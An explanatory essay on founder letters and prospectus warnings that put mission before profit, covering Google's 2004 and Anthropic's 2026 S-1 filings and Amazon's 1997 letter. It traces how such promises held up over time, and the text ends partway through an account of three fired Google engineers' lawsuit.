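# Founder letters and prospectus warnings that put mission before profit, and how they held up

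## What a prospectus is, and the kinds of promise and warning it can contain

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. The larger part of that form, the prospectus, also goes to investors. Most of a prospectus consists of accounts, descriptions of the business and warnings, but a few companies have also used theirs to tell buyers that money will not always come first. In Google's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004), the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin wrote that they were willing to give up some short-term gains to do good in the world. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, told investors that it must weigh their returns against the long-term benefit of humanity.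 How much such a statement is worth later depends a good deal on where it appears in the filing, because different parts have different authors and give disappointed investors different remedies.

### From draft to first trade

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The SEC's *Going Public* explains that the company must file a registration statement (for most American companies, the S-1) before it offers the shares, and that it cannot sell any until SEC staff declare the statement "effective". Companies usually spend months drafting the statement before they file it.

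A company often starts by sending the SEC a draft, which the staff reviews in private. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent in a draft, in a short notice that gave neither a price nor a number of shares. A draft has little legal weight at this stage because, according to the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), nobody has to sign it and it does not count as filed. The first public filing must come at least 15 days before the company starts its formal pitch to investors, and it must include signatures, signed audit reports and the consents of experts. The company must also publish its earlier drafts, so a reader can check whether a promise or a warning grew or shrank during review. The letters between the staff and the company become public no sooner than 20 business days after the effective date.

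Anthropic's public S-1 followed on October 26. Its cover has the standard notice that the information is incomplete and may change, and leaves the price and share count blank. A company fills in the blanks and answers the staff's comments by filing amendments. Google filed at least nine in 2004. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expected an amendment to include Anthropic's third-quarter results and its price. The underwriters, the investment banks that sell the shares, often wait for the first round of comments before they print a preliminary prospectus, according to the accounting firm RSM. Executives then take that document on the road show, a series of meetings with large investors. Pricing and closing typically come within two weeks of the road show's start, according to Free Writings' *What’s the Deal?* (2022). Trading usually begins the morning after the staff has declared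 the statement effective and the company and its banks have set the price. From then on, the company must file regular public reports. The staff's declaration is not an endorsement, and the covers of both filings warn that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

The SEC's "gun-jumping" rules limit what a company and its founders may say while it is going public. Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reported that the chairman, Paul Atkins, would welcome reform of the rules, which have not been updated in more than 20 years. Page and Brin alluded to such limits in their letter when they warned that they would find it difficult to answer investors' questions during the offering. A founder letter is therefore probably more important than its length suggests, because it is one of the few places where founders can address every buyer in their own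 voice.

Lawyers draft most of the rest. The firm Wilson Sonsini appears on the covers of both Google's and Anthropic's filings, 22 years apart. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how that firm, and Cooley and Wachtell on OpenAI's side, would word a risk factor about the end of civilization. Page wrote Google's letter in the first person, with frequent mentions of "Sergey and I", and it was plainly not lawyers' prose. Battelle Media's *Now That The Other Shoe Has Dropped* (2004) imagined the bankers and venture investors rolling their eyes as the founders insisted on the letter.

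Section 6(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which McGraw Hill's *Appendix VI* reprints, requires the company, its chief executive, its finance and accounting chiefs and a majority of its board to sign the registration statement. On Google's first filing, the lines for three outside directors are blank, which the majority rule allows. One signature page covers the whole statement, so Google's finance chief, George Reyes, signed a document that included "Don't be evil".

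### Four kinds of statement

In Google's founder letter, under the heading "Don't be evil", Page and Brin wrote that shareholders would do better in the long run if the company did good things, "even if we forgo some short term gains". This is an aspiration, so no investor could ask a court to make Google forgo a gain. A buyer might sue for fraud, claiming the founders never meant it, but courts dismiss many such claims because they consider the language puffery, too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Management can replace an aspiration, or quietly stop repeating it, without anyone's consent.

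Later in the same filing, Google told investors that because insiders would hold most of the votes, "we may take actions that our stockholders do not view as beneficial". This is a risk factor, a passage warning of something that could make the investment lose value. Nobody can enforce it, because it doesn't commit the company to anything. Legally, it serves mainly as a defense, because under the bespeaks caution doctrine a specific warning beside a forecast can defeat a claim that the forecast was misleading. Investors can sue if the warning itself was misleading, for instance if it described something that had already happened as only a possibility. The company can rewrite its risk factors in later reports without a vote, as long as they stay accurate.

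The length of a company's risk factors is a poor guide to its commitment. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk factors in Anthropic's filing at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing by Facebook's parent, Meta. Anthropic's include possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. The objection is fair as a comment on public information, but risk factors exist to inform investors, so a harm to the world belongs there insofar as it could also cost shareholders money.

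A charter purpose has more legal force. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the document that creates the company and sets its basic rules, and companies attach it to the S-1 as an exhibit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called this a bigger deal than Google's mantra and said it could lead some investors to discount the stock. But Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets only stockholders with a minimum stake sue over the balancing, so anyone who can sue to protect the public benefit would do so at the expense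 of their own returns. To change the purpose, a board normally has to propose an amendment and win a stockholder vote.

Dual-class shares give some holders, usually founders, a larger share of the votes than of the equity. Google sold the public Class A shares with one vote each, while insiders held Class B shares with ten. Such a voting rule needs very little enforcement. The extra votes count at every election of directors, and if the company miscounted them, a stockholder could ask a Delaware court to correct the result. Changing the rule takes a charter amendment, on which the favored holders also vote. Google changed its own rule just before the IPO. The existing charter would have automatically converted a class of ten-vote stock into one-vote stock at a qualifying public offering. The board authorized an amendment to preserve the ten votes, and the company expected its stockholders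 to approve it before the offering closed.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and its stockholders. Page and Brin acknowledged this duty in their letter. A founder letter does not release directors from it, and neither do extra votes that let founders choose the directors. A stockholder who thinks the directors have breached the duty can bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the corporation's behalf.

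### Who answers for a false statement

Securities law imposes liability for statements that were false or misleading when made, so a broken promise is not enough by itself. If Page and Brin meant what they wrote in 2004, changing their minds in 2010 would not have made the original letter fraudulent. Investors can sue mainly under three provisions: Sections 11 and 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act, and Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general antifraud rule, adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The text of the two sections is in the U.S. Code under *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* and the provisions that follow it.

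| | Section 11 | Section 12(a)(2) | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | The registration statement, as it stood when it became effective | A prospectus or oral communication used to sell the shares | Any statement connected with buying or selling a security |
| Defendants | The company, everyone who signed, all directors, the underwriters, and experts for their own parts | Whoever offered or sold the shares to the buyer | Whoever made the statement |
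| Fault | None needed for the company; the others must prove they had reasonable grounds for belief | The seller must prove that reasonable care would not have revealed the falsehood | The investor must prove intent or recklessness |
| Reliance | Usually not needed | Not needed | Needed, though courts often presume it for widely traded shares |
| Remedy | The fall in value, up to the offering price | Money back with interest, or damages if the buyer has sold | Losses that the fraud caused |
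| Time limit | One year from discovery, three from the offering | One year from discovery, three from the sale | Two years from discovery, five from the violation |

Companies have most reason to fear Section 11. Suppose a buyer pays $50 a share in the offering and sues when the shares are worth $30. The claim is for $20 a share, less any part of the fall that the defendants can prove had causes other than the misstatement or omission. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated as a prudent person would in managing their own property, but the company has no such defense. The section covers everyone who was a director at the time of filing, whether or not they signed, and any waiver of buyers' rights is void.

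A founder letter's legal weight depends partly on whether it is inside the registration statement. Google's letter began on page i in April 2004. By Google's *Amendment No. 9 to Form S-1* (2004), it had moved to page 27, behind the risk factors. The move made the letter less prominent but did not change its legal position. A false statement of material fact in it would still have exposed the company to liability under Section 11, without investors having to prove that anyone lied. Page and Brin also planned to include a similar letter in each annual report. An investor suing over the same false statement there would normally have to use Rule 10b-5 and prove intent or recklessness. If a founder repeated the statement to investors on the road show, Section 12(a)(2) could also apply.

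Putting a founder's letter in the filing makes it only a limited guarantee. Much of what founders write about their mission is not a statement of material fact, and including vague language in a filing does not make it more specific. Liability under Section 11 also lasts at most three years, even if the founder promises decades of patience.

### Constrain, excuse, permit

A statement can have effects beyond legal liability, so it also makes sense to look at what happened after the company published it. The statement constrained the company if it led the company to accept a disadvantage it would otherwise have avoided. It excused the company if the company, or someone acting for it, used the statement to defeat a complaint. It gave managers permission if it let them resist investors. The same statement can have all three of these effects or none of them.

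Larkfield, an invented company, makes household chemicals. One solvent brings in $90 million of its $300 million yearly profit. In a risk factor in its prospectus, Larkfield warned that it might withdraw products it believed to be seriously harmful, even lawful and profitable ones. Two years after the IPO, its scientists link the solvent to lung disease. Larkfield stops selling it, and the shares fall by a quarter.

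An investor sues, claiming that Larkfield hid the danger of a voluntary withdrawal. Larkfield's lawyers point to the risk factor and the judge dismisses the case, so the warning has excused the company. A hedge fund then demands that Larkfield bring back the solvent and nominates its own candidates for the board. Larkfield's managers reply that they told every buyer of the stock this could happen. Enough stockholders side with them to defeat the fund, so the warning has also given the managers permission to keep the solvent off the market.

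It is harder to establish whether the warning constrained anyone. The $90 million is a real cost, but Larkfield might have paid it without the warning, out of fear of injury suits or a government ban. The warning constrained the company only if it changed the decision. Good evidence would be board minutes in which directors cited it, or a rival that had the same science but no such warning and kept selling. Court rulings and board elections leave a public record when a warning serves as an excuse or permission, but constraint often depends on a private conversation, so outsiders will miss some cases. They will also hear some false claims of constraint, because companies like to credit their principles for what they did out of prudence.

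Now suppose Larkfield reads the same science and keeps selling. Nobody can force a withdrawal, because the warning said only that the company "may" make one. If the injuries become public and the shares fall, the warning is also a weak defense, since it covered a withdrawal and not the harm itself. And if the company already knew of the injuries on the effective date, leaving them out of the registration statement could support a Section 11 claim. Larkfield could have made a stronger commitment by putting the sentence in its charter and changing "may" to "must". A stockholder would then have had grounds to sue, and the board would have needed a stockholder vote to remove it.

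## Long-term value before short-term profit: Amazon's 1997 shareholder letter

When the fictional company Larkfield withdrew its solvent, it gave up $90 million a year and expected nothing back. Many companies that warn of low profits propose something milder, which is to earn less now because they hope to earn more later. Jeff Bezos, the founder of the online retailer Amazon, gave the best-known warning of this kind in his first letter to shareholders. He asked them only to wait for profits, so Amazon's later success isn't proof that investors will accept sacrifice in general.

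The difference between delayed and forgone profit matters because an investor can calculate whether delayed profit is worth the wait. Someone who wants a return of 10% a year should be willing to give up $100 of profit today for anything above about $259 in ten years. Forgone profit never arrives, so there is no later sum to compare. The investor may still accept the loss out of sympathy with the company's aims, or because the shares are cheap enough to make up for it.

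### Losses in the prospectus, reasons in the letter

Amazon went public in May 1997, selling three million shares at $18 each, as Amazon (1997) announced. Bezos wrote his letter for that year's annual report, so buyers in the offering could not have read it before they bought. The risk factors in Amazon's *Amendment No. 5 to Form S-1* (1997) warned them of "substantial operating losses for the foreseeable future" and said the losses would grow. Amazon had lost $5.8 million in 1996 and another $3.0 million in the first quarter of 1997. The filing tied the expected losses to heavy spending on marketing and technology but gave no assurance that the spending would pay off. Amazon also told investors not to rely on a newspaper article that had reported Bezos as saying the company could easily be profitable if it were not investing so much.

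Bezos argued that focusing on the long term would pay off, but he did so only in the shareholder letter, not in the registration statement. An investor who thought the argument was misleading would therefore have had to sue under Rule 10b-5 rather than Section 11.

### What Bezos committed Amazon to

The letter, which Amazon reprinted in full in April 2026, has a section headed "It's All About the Long Term". Bezos wrote there that long-term shareholder value would be a fundamental measure of Amazon's success, and that it would come from market leadership. Amazon would choose investments that strengthened that leadership, regardless of their effect on short-term profit or Wall Street's reaction. Customers came first in his list of commitments, but he presented serving them as a way to gain market leadership and, through it, shareholder value.

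Amazon made some fairly specific commitments in the letter. If it had to choose between making its reported earnings look good and maximizing the present value of its future cash flows, it would "take the cash flows." It would make bold investments, knowing that some would fail, measure the results, and drop whatever did not earn an acceptable return. It would also explain its reasoning on large bets, as far as competition allowed. Bezos proposed to judge the company by its customer numbers, revenue growth, repeat purchases and brand. Shareholders could follow most of these from year to year, long before any profit appeared. For instance, repeat customers' share of orders rose from 46% in the last quarter of 1996 to 58% a year later.

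However, Bezos kept his commitments flexible by setting no date for the long term, no limit on losses and no figure for an acceptable return. He did not claim that his philosophy was the right one, and asked shareholders only to check that it suited them.

### The record

Over the next three years Amazon did well on Bezos's chosen measures, but its losses grew. Sales rose from $148 million in 1997 to $2.76 billion in 2000, when the net loss reached $1.4 billion. According to the venture investor Tunguz, the share price, adjusted for later splits, fell from a peak of $5.33 to $0.298, a drop of 94%. The offering price was about $0.075 on the same basis, so anyone who had bought in 1997 and held was still well ahead at the bottom. Those who bought at the peak in December 1999 did not break even until 2009.

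*Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders* (Bezos, 2001) began with the word "Ouch". Bezos admitted that Amazon had lost a significant amount on its stakes in Pets.com and living.com, two online retailers that closed in 2000. Amazon had invested in the belief that the internet was a "land rush", a metaphor he now thought was largely no longer useful. It had also refused to put in more money to keep the two companies alive. A reporter in IT World Canada's *Bezos asks shareholders to forgive* called the tone "serious grovelling", but Bezos was doing roughly what he had said in 1997 he would do, which was to make bets, accept that some would lose, drop those and explain his decisions.

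The rest of the 2001 letter is harder to reconcile with the 1997 one. Bezos wrote that the company's top priority was to reach a pro forma operating profit, which leaves out some of the costs that standard accounting includes, in the fourth quarter of that year. He reported that the pro forma operating loss had shrunk to 6% of sales in the last quarter of 2000, but did not mention the net loss for the year. The target was a concession for a company that had promised to put its long-term position ahead of Wall Street's reactions, though probably a necessary one while internet companies could not raise money. Amazon met the target and reported its first quarterly net profit, of $5 million. Its first full year of profit was 2003, when it earned $35 million.

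Amazon kept its long-term plan in the meantime. Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as chief executive in 2021, recalled in the company's shareholder letter for 2022 that Amazon had needed letters of credit to buy its holiday stock in 2001, yet had cut prices in most categories. In the letter for 2003, Bezos defended low margins as the way to a larger total profit in the long term.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other businesses, was a longer test of patience. Amazon started work on it in 2003 and launched its first services in 2006. According to Jassy, people inside and outside the company asked during the 2008–2009 recession why a retailer was spending so much on it. At a planning review in 2014, a senior leader was still asking why Amazon was in the business. AWS's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2014, by the figures in Amazon's letter for 2024, and $129 billion in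 2025. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS earned $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion in operating income in the third quarter of 2026.

Logistics also took more than $100 billion of capital in the fifteen years or so to the end of 2021, Jassy wrote in Amazon's letter for 2021. Amazon doubled its warehouse network in the last two of those years to meet pandemic demand, then worked to reduce the extra costs. It also kept dropping products and businesses that did not work, including a phone, a chain of bookstores and a telemedicine service, and it cut 27,000 corporate jobs.

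The outcome of Amazon's largest bet is still unknown. The company spent $128 billion on capital projects in 2025. In February 2026 it forecast about $200 billion for the year and later raised the figure to $220 billion, most of it for AI data centers. Free cash flow, the cash from operations that remains after buying property and equipment, was $14.8 billion in the year to September 2025 and negative $42.4 billion in the following year. Meanwhile the operating margin reached a record 13.9%. Jassy is asking shareholders to look past poor cash flow while earnings are excellent, whereas Bezos asked them in 1997 to look past poor earnings to future cash.

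This doesn't break the promise, which concerned future cash flows, but nobody can yet check whether Amazon is keeping it. Jassy's defense in the April 2026 letter was that Amazon pays for data centers 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for using them, that the buildings last 30 years or more (though the chips last only five or six), and that customers have already committed to a substantial part of the new capacity. He also called AI a "land rush", the metaphor Bezos had stopped using after Pets.com. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it reported its results in October (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

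### Why the letter lasted

In his letter for 1998, collected in *All Amazon Shareholder Letters*, Bezos explained why he was reprinting the 1997 letter for the first time. Amazon was printing more than 200,000 copies that year, up from about 13,000, so most readers were new, and he suggested that they read the section on the long term twice. He was still attaching the 1997 letter in 2021, when he wrote his last letter as chief executive. Jassy has kept the practice, appending it to his first letter, in 2022, and to his fifth, in April 2026, each time writing that it was as true as in 1997. Amazon also quotes it on its *Corporate governance* page and asks shareholders there to make sure the company's approach fits their own.

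Reprinting the letter every year probably left Amazon with more patient shareholders, because people who wanted quick profits had fair notice and could sell. Dropping the letter would also have been embarrassing. But reprinting costs very little, and a company could do it for decades without earning anyone's trust.

Bezos's own stake made the promise more believable at first. After the offering he held about 41% of the shares and his family another 10%, together enough to outvote everyone else, and he bore a large part of the losses when the share price fell in 2000 and 2001. His stake can't explain the later years, because by 2021 other people owned more than seven-eighths of the shares, according to Amazon's letter for 2020, and Jassy is a hired manager.

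Regular figures seem to have mattered more over time. Amazon attached the already familiar 1997 letter to its April 2026 letter, as usual. Its shares rose more than 5% that day, and SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026) suggested that one reason was the new numbers Jassy gave on AWS's AI business.

The most important explanation is probably that Bezos asked shareholders only to delay their returns. They could disagree with him about timing or the merits of a particular bet, but they shared his goal. Directors who approved years of losses could honestly say that they were trying to make the stockholders richer.

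### The companies that did not survive

All these explanations start from the fact that Amazon succeeded, so they are open to the objection of survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a strategy only by the companies that survived. Quartz's *Bezos's 1997 shareholder letter charted Amazon's success* treated the letter as a roadmap, which is easy to do in hindsight. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Net Bookshop Amazon.com Files to Sell 2.5 Million Shares in IPO* took the view, sensible in 1997, that Amazon's business had few barriers to entry and would depend on price and speed.

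Bezos himself supplied some of the best evidence for the objection. He wrote in 2001 that Pets.com and living.com might have reached the scale they needed if their financing had lasted longer. Amazon ended 2000 with $1.1 billion in cash and securities, thanks to convertible bonds it had sold in Europe early that year, before the markets closed to internet companies. If it had tried to sell them a few months later, it might have gone bankrupt. Amazon's history alone can't show how often such promises succeed, because an investor would also need to count the companies that asked for the same patience and failed.

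Survivorship bias matters less for the narrower question of whether the letter affected what Amazon did. The letter clearly gave managers permission to run losses, since they could answer complaints by pointing to what they had told shareholders every year. There is weaker evidence that it constrained their decisions. Bezos wrote in the letter for 2003 that the long-term approach drove many concrete decisions, and Jassy credited it for the spending on AWS in 2008. But both had reason to credit the company's principles, and a founder who already believed in scale would probably have made the same choices without a letter.

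### Workers and sellers

Critics also say that talk of the long term made it easier to overlook harm to people who were not shareholders. The legal scholar Lina Khan argued in 2017 that investors' willingness to fund growth ahead of profit had let Amazon price below cost and gain power over the merchants who depend on it. Most products sold on the site now come from independent merchants, yet Jassy hardly mentioned them in his April 2026 shareholder letter. An analyst in Modern Retail's *What Amazon CEO Andy Jassy’s annual letter to shareholders didn’t say* (2026) called the omission "striking".

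Amazon's own letters contain some of the evidence on how it treats workers. In 2021 Bezos rejected reports that Amazon treated its warehouse staff as robots, but he conceded that it needed to do better and added the aim of being "Earth's Best Employer". A year later Jassy gave Amazon's injury rate as 6.4 in warehouses, where other companies averaged 5.5, and 7.6 in delivery, where they averaged 9.1. He called this about average and said it was not good enough.

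None of this shows that executives used the 1997 letter to justify injuries or high fees. The fairer complaint is that the letter set no standard for judging either. Bezos promised workers little beyond hard work and stock options, and he promised sellers nothing because Amazon had no marketplace yet. A company that measures itself by long-term shareholder value will count harm to other people only when it expects the harm to reduce that value.

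### A precedent for a pause?

An AI developer that wanted to warn investors about a pause could copy much of Bezos's method. It could give the warning early, repeat it as shareholders change, and publish measures that investors can check before any money comes in. A short pause might also fit his reasoning. If it cost a few months of revenue but prevented an accident that would have ruined the company, shareholders would be better off.

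A long pause could be different, because rivals might take the customers for good. The company would then forgo the profit, and nothing in Amazon's record shows that public shareholders will accept that. Bezos's argument would count against such a pause. He accepted losses to win market leadership and wanted to move quickly while the opportunity lasted, whereas a company that pauses alone risks losing its lead. Jassy used the same reasoning in 2026 to defend spending more on AI, and sooner.

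## A promise to forgo gains for the good of the world: Google's 2004 letter

In their 2004 letter, "'An Owner's Manual' for Google's Shareholders", Larry Page and Sergey Brin mostly asked investors to wait for their returns, as Bezos had asked Amazon's. They also seemed to ask investors to give up money so that the company could do good, which Bezos had never asked, but they justified doing good as better for shareholders in the long term.

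The clearest exception comes near the end of Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, which says the founders intended to put about 1% of the company's equity and profits into a charitable foundation. Shareholders would not get that money back. Google followed up in October 2005 by setting aside three million shares, about 1% of its stock, for philanthropy.

### What Page and Brin committed Google to

Page and Brin took much of the letter from Warren Buffett, who had written an owner's manual for Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders. Like Buffett, they refused to smooth earnings from quarter to quarter. They also planned to give no earnings guidance, the forecasts that most large companies offer to analysts, and would "respectfully decline" if asked. Chief executive Eric Schmidt, quoted in the book *Google Speaks*, gave the practical reason that quarterly forecasts could get in the way of running the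 business.

The founders' "long term" was fairly short. They usually expected a project to show some benefit within a year or two, and they planned around scenarios three to five years ahead. They were willing to take risks, such as funding a project with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. Such a project earns $100 million on average, so an investor with a diversified portfolio should be glad for Google to fund it at any cost well below that. They also expected to spend the vast majority of Google's resources on search and advertising.

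The letter's most specific promise was about search, and anyone could check it later, unlike "Don't be evil". Google said it did not accept payment for its search results, for including a site in them, or for updating a site's listing more often. It sold advertising beside the results and labeled it, as a well-run newspaper separates its articles from its advertisements.

Finally, Page and Brin explained why Class B shares would carry ten votes each and Class A shares only one. By the share counts in *Amendment No. 9 to Form S-1*, Class A would make up 12.4% of the stock after the offering but carry 1.4% of the votes. Page, Brin and Schmidt would together have 37.6% of the votes, and all the directors and executives 61.4%. Class B holders could outvote everyone else as long as they held more than one-eleventh of the stock. Page and Brin expected their own control to grow as other insiders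 sold. They argued that the structure would help Google meet its "responsibility to the world" because no outsider could buy the company or force decisions on it.

### What changed between April and August

The SEC did not let the filing through easily. Search Engine Watch's *The Google IPO* (2005) reports that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained the SEC staff's letters to Google a year later and described the "many hoops" they revealed. Page and Brin revised their own letter heavily before the offering, and many of the edits look like the work of careful lawyers.

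In Google's *Form S-1* (2004), filed in April, the founders were confident that their share structure would bring shareholders "the greatest economic returns". By August they were confident only that it would "benefit" shareholders. In April they cited academic studies showing that dual-class shares had not hurt share prices, and in August they added that other studies had found the opposite. They also changed their warning that new investors would have less influence than at most public companies, now telling them to expect little. They added a paragraph on the risks of thinking long term, including the possibility that it was the wrong strategy. They kept their hope of making the world a better place, but added a promise to be mindful of shareholders, employees, customers and business partners.

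The sentence about forgoing short-term gains did not change during a summer of editing, probably because it carried much less legal risk than a claim about returns or share prices.

### The promises beside the warnings

| Subject | Founders' letter | Closest risk factor |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | No smoothing and no traditional guidance | Results may fall below expectations and bring down the share price |
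| Risky projects | Major bets, though most resources go to the main businesses | The results of "risky projects" may make earnings fluctuate |
| Doing good | Worth doing even at some short-term cost | None, beyond a mention of long-term goals |
| Search results | No payment for results or inclusion | None on payment; spammers may manipulate the results |
| Votes | The structure should benefit everyone, new investors included | Concentrated control "will limit your ability to influence corporate matters" |
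| Dividends | Nothing | None expected in the foreseeable future |

Google's warning about voting control was firmer than the founders' promise. Page and Brin believed that their control would be good for shareholders, but Google stated as a fact that this control would limit what shareholders could do. The dividend warning had no accompanying promise.

The founders offered only an aspiration to do good. Because the letter was part of the prospectus, investors had notice that Google might pass up a profit, but they did not learn what kind, how much, or who would decide. Battelle Media was skeptical of the whole exercise in April 2004. Drawing on experience at Wired, which had once planned an unconventional offering of its own, it argued that high-minded claims about changing business rarely come true and that making them is never in anyone's interest.

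### Guidance, bets and cash

The auction was the first test of the letter's commitments. Page and Brin wanted small investors to have a fair chance at the shares and hoped for a fairly stable price afterward. According to Fortune (2024), Google had expected a price between $106 and $135 but settled for $85, and the shares closed at $100.30 on the first day. Google received about $216 million less for the 14.1 million shares it sold than they were worth at that closing price.

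Google has kept its promise on earnings guidance. The first serious test came in January 2006, when its quarterly profit fell short of analysts' forecasts and the shares dropped about 7% the next day. Other companies guide analysts to a lower number before a shortfall, but Google had not done so and did not start afterward. It still gives no quarterly forecast of revenue or profit, although it does forecast its capital spending. In its *2005 Founders' Letter*, Google credited itself with keeping a consistent long-term focus. It gave up little by keeping the policy once profits were growing quickly, and the founders plainly wanted the policy anyway.

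They also made the large bets they had described. Google started work on self-driving cars in 2009 and bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Alphabet, the parent company created in 2015, lost more than $4 billion in 2024 on the ventures it groups as "Other Bets". In November 2022 the hedge fund TCI, which had a stake of about $6 billion, demanded that Alphabet cut its staff and its losses on the cars. TCI had no realistic way to win a vote, and Alphabet kept the car business. But it announced 12,000 job cuts two months later, so voting control did not make its managers indifferent to investors.

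Alphabet began buying back its own shares in 2015. In April 2024 it declared its first dividend, of 20 cents a share, and authorized another $70 billion of buybacks the same day. Google had warned nearly 20 years earlier that it did not intend to pay dividends, but the dividend broke no promise because the warning covered only the company's plans at the time. Much of the money that Google earned and did not spend on its unconventional projects has gone to shareholders through buybacks and dividends.

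### China

In January 2006 Google opened google.cn, a search site that omitted results the Chinese government had banned. Until then it had served Chinese users from abroad, over connections that the authorities often slowed or blocked. Both supporters and critics of the decision appealed to the motto. Schmidt said at the World Economic Forum that Google had used an "evil scale" and decided that not serving Chinese users at all would be worse. Chris Smith, who chaired the House subcommittee on human rights, accused the company of enabling evil for profit.

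Some shareholders then tried to hold Google to its values by proposing, at the 2007 and 2008 annual meetings, that the company adopt policies against censorship. The board opposed the proposals, and they failed. Brin abstained in 2008, saying he agreed with the spirit of the proposals.

On January 12, 2010, David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, announced that hackers in China had stolen some of the company's intellectual property and had tried to get into the Gmail accounts of human-rights activists. He wrote that Google would no longer censor its results, and gave the attack and China's growing limits on free speech as reasons. He did not cite the letter or the motto. In March, Google redirected google.cn to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. The Wall Street Journal reported that Brin, who was born in the Soviet Union, had argued for a change of course, while Schmidt had argued for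 staying.

Page and Brin had told investors that they might forgo short-term gains for the sake of the long term, but in China they gave up mostly long-term gains. Analysts estimated Google's Chinese revenue at a few hundred million dollars a year, or 1 to 2% of the total. The larger loss was the chance to compete for decades in the country with the most internet users in the world. The size of that loss is uncertain, since Google was already well behind its Chinese rival Baidu.

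Google also reconsidered the decision. In 2018 The Intercept revealed that the company was building a censored search app for China, called Dragonfly. Employees protested, and Google told the Senate in 2019 that it had ended the project.

### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Google's employees had more success invoking "Don't be evil" in 2018 than anyone else has had. After learning that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a program that used AI to analyze drone footage, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, then Google's chief executive, to cancel the contract. They argued that the motto was one of the things that set Google apart from Microsoft and Amazon, so the company could not excuse itself by pointing to what its competitors did. About a dozen employees resigned.

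In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. Days later Pichai published AI principles in which he pledged that Google would not develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. That October the company dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

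The Maven contract was worth only around $15 million at first, although internal emails that reporters obtained mentioned the prospect of $250 million a year. Still, managers had wanted the work, and the people who persuaded them to give it up had quoted the company's own words to them.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Several reporters recalled the old motto. Human-rights groups and some employees objected, but this time it made no difference. The principles were a company policy, so Google could change them without approval from its stockholders or anyone else.

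### Search results and advertising

Google had promised not to take payment for inclusion, but in 2012 it replaced its free product search with Google Shopping, which listed only merchants who paid. MarTech's *Once Deemed Evil, Google Now Embraces “Paid Inclusion”* (2012) contrasted the change with the "Don't be evil" creed. Its follow-up, *Google’s Broken Promises & Who’s Running The Search Engine?*, compared Google Shopping to a newspaper that covered only companies that had paid for coverage.

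Susan Wojcicki, a senior vice president, told analysts that the paid shopping listings were not paid inclusion, a term she reserved for unlabeled paid listings in search results. Search Engine Land replied that neither the industry nor the Federal Trade Commission had ever defined it that way. The 2004 letter supports the critics on this point, because Page and Brin ruled out payment for inclusion in one sentence and promised to label advertisements in another. Google could answer more convincingly that the shopping listings were advertisements and its main results remained free. It kept the paid model until 2020, when it reopened its Shopping tab to free listings as stores moved online during the pandemic.

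The antitrust cases concern a different kind of conduct. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. Those payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. He also found that Google could raise the price of its text ads without worrying about competitors. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized two markets for technology that publishers use to sell ad space. The judges were not deciding whether Google had kept its 2004 promises, and neither found that it sold places in its ordinary search results.

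The evidence in Mehta's case does bear on the separation between search and advertising. In 2019 emails, Ben Gomes, then the head of search, worried that his team was becoming more involved with ads than was good for the product. In 2017, the European Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above those of rivals, which is hard to reconcile with "unbiased and objective" results. Texas and nine other states did cite the motto in a 2020 suit over advertising technology, writing in their introduction that Google had dropped it. They used it to make the company look bad, and their legal claims did not depend on it.

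### The motto in the code of conduct and in court

Google also put "Don't be evil" in the code of conduct its employees had to follow, and for years the code opened with it. Alphabet chose "Do the right thing" for its own code in 2015. In the spring of 2018, Google cut the motto from the opening of its code and left it only in the last line, with an instruction to employees to speak up if they saw something they thought was wrong. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the words in the prospectus were never legally binding. Three former employees tried to find out whether the words were binding in the code of conduct.

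In November 2019, Google fired Paul Duke, Sophie Waldman and Rebecca Rivers, software engineers who had organized colleagues that year against working with US Customs and Border Protection. Two years later they sued in a California state court, arguing that Google's "don't be evil" code was part of their employment contract and that the company had dismissed them for obeying it. According to ABA Journal's *Google violated its 'don’t be evil' code*, Google said they had accessed information outside the scope of their jobs. The three replied that every employee could see it.

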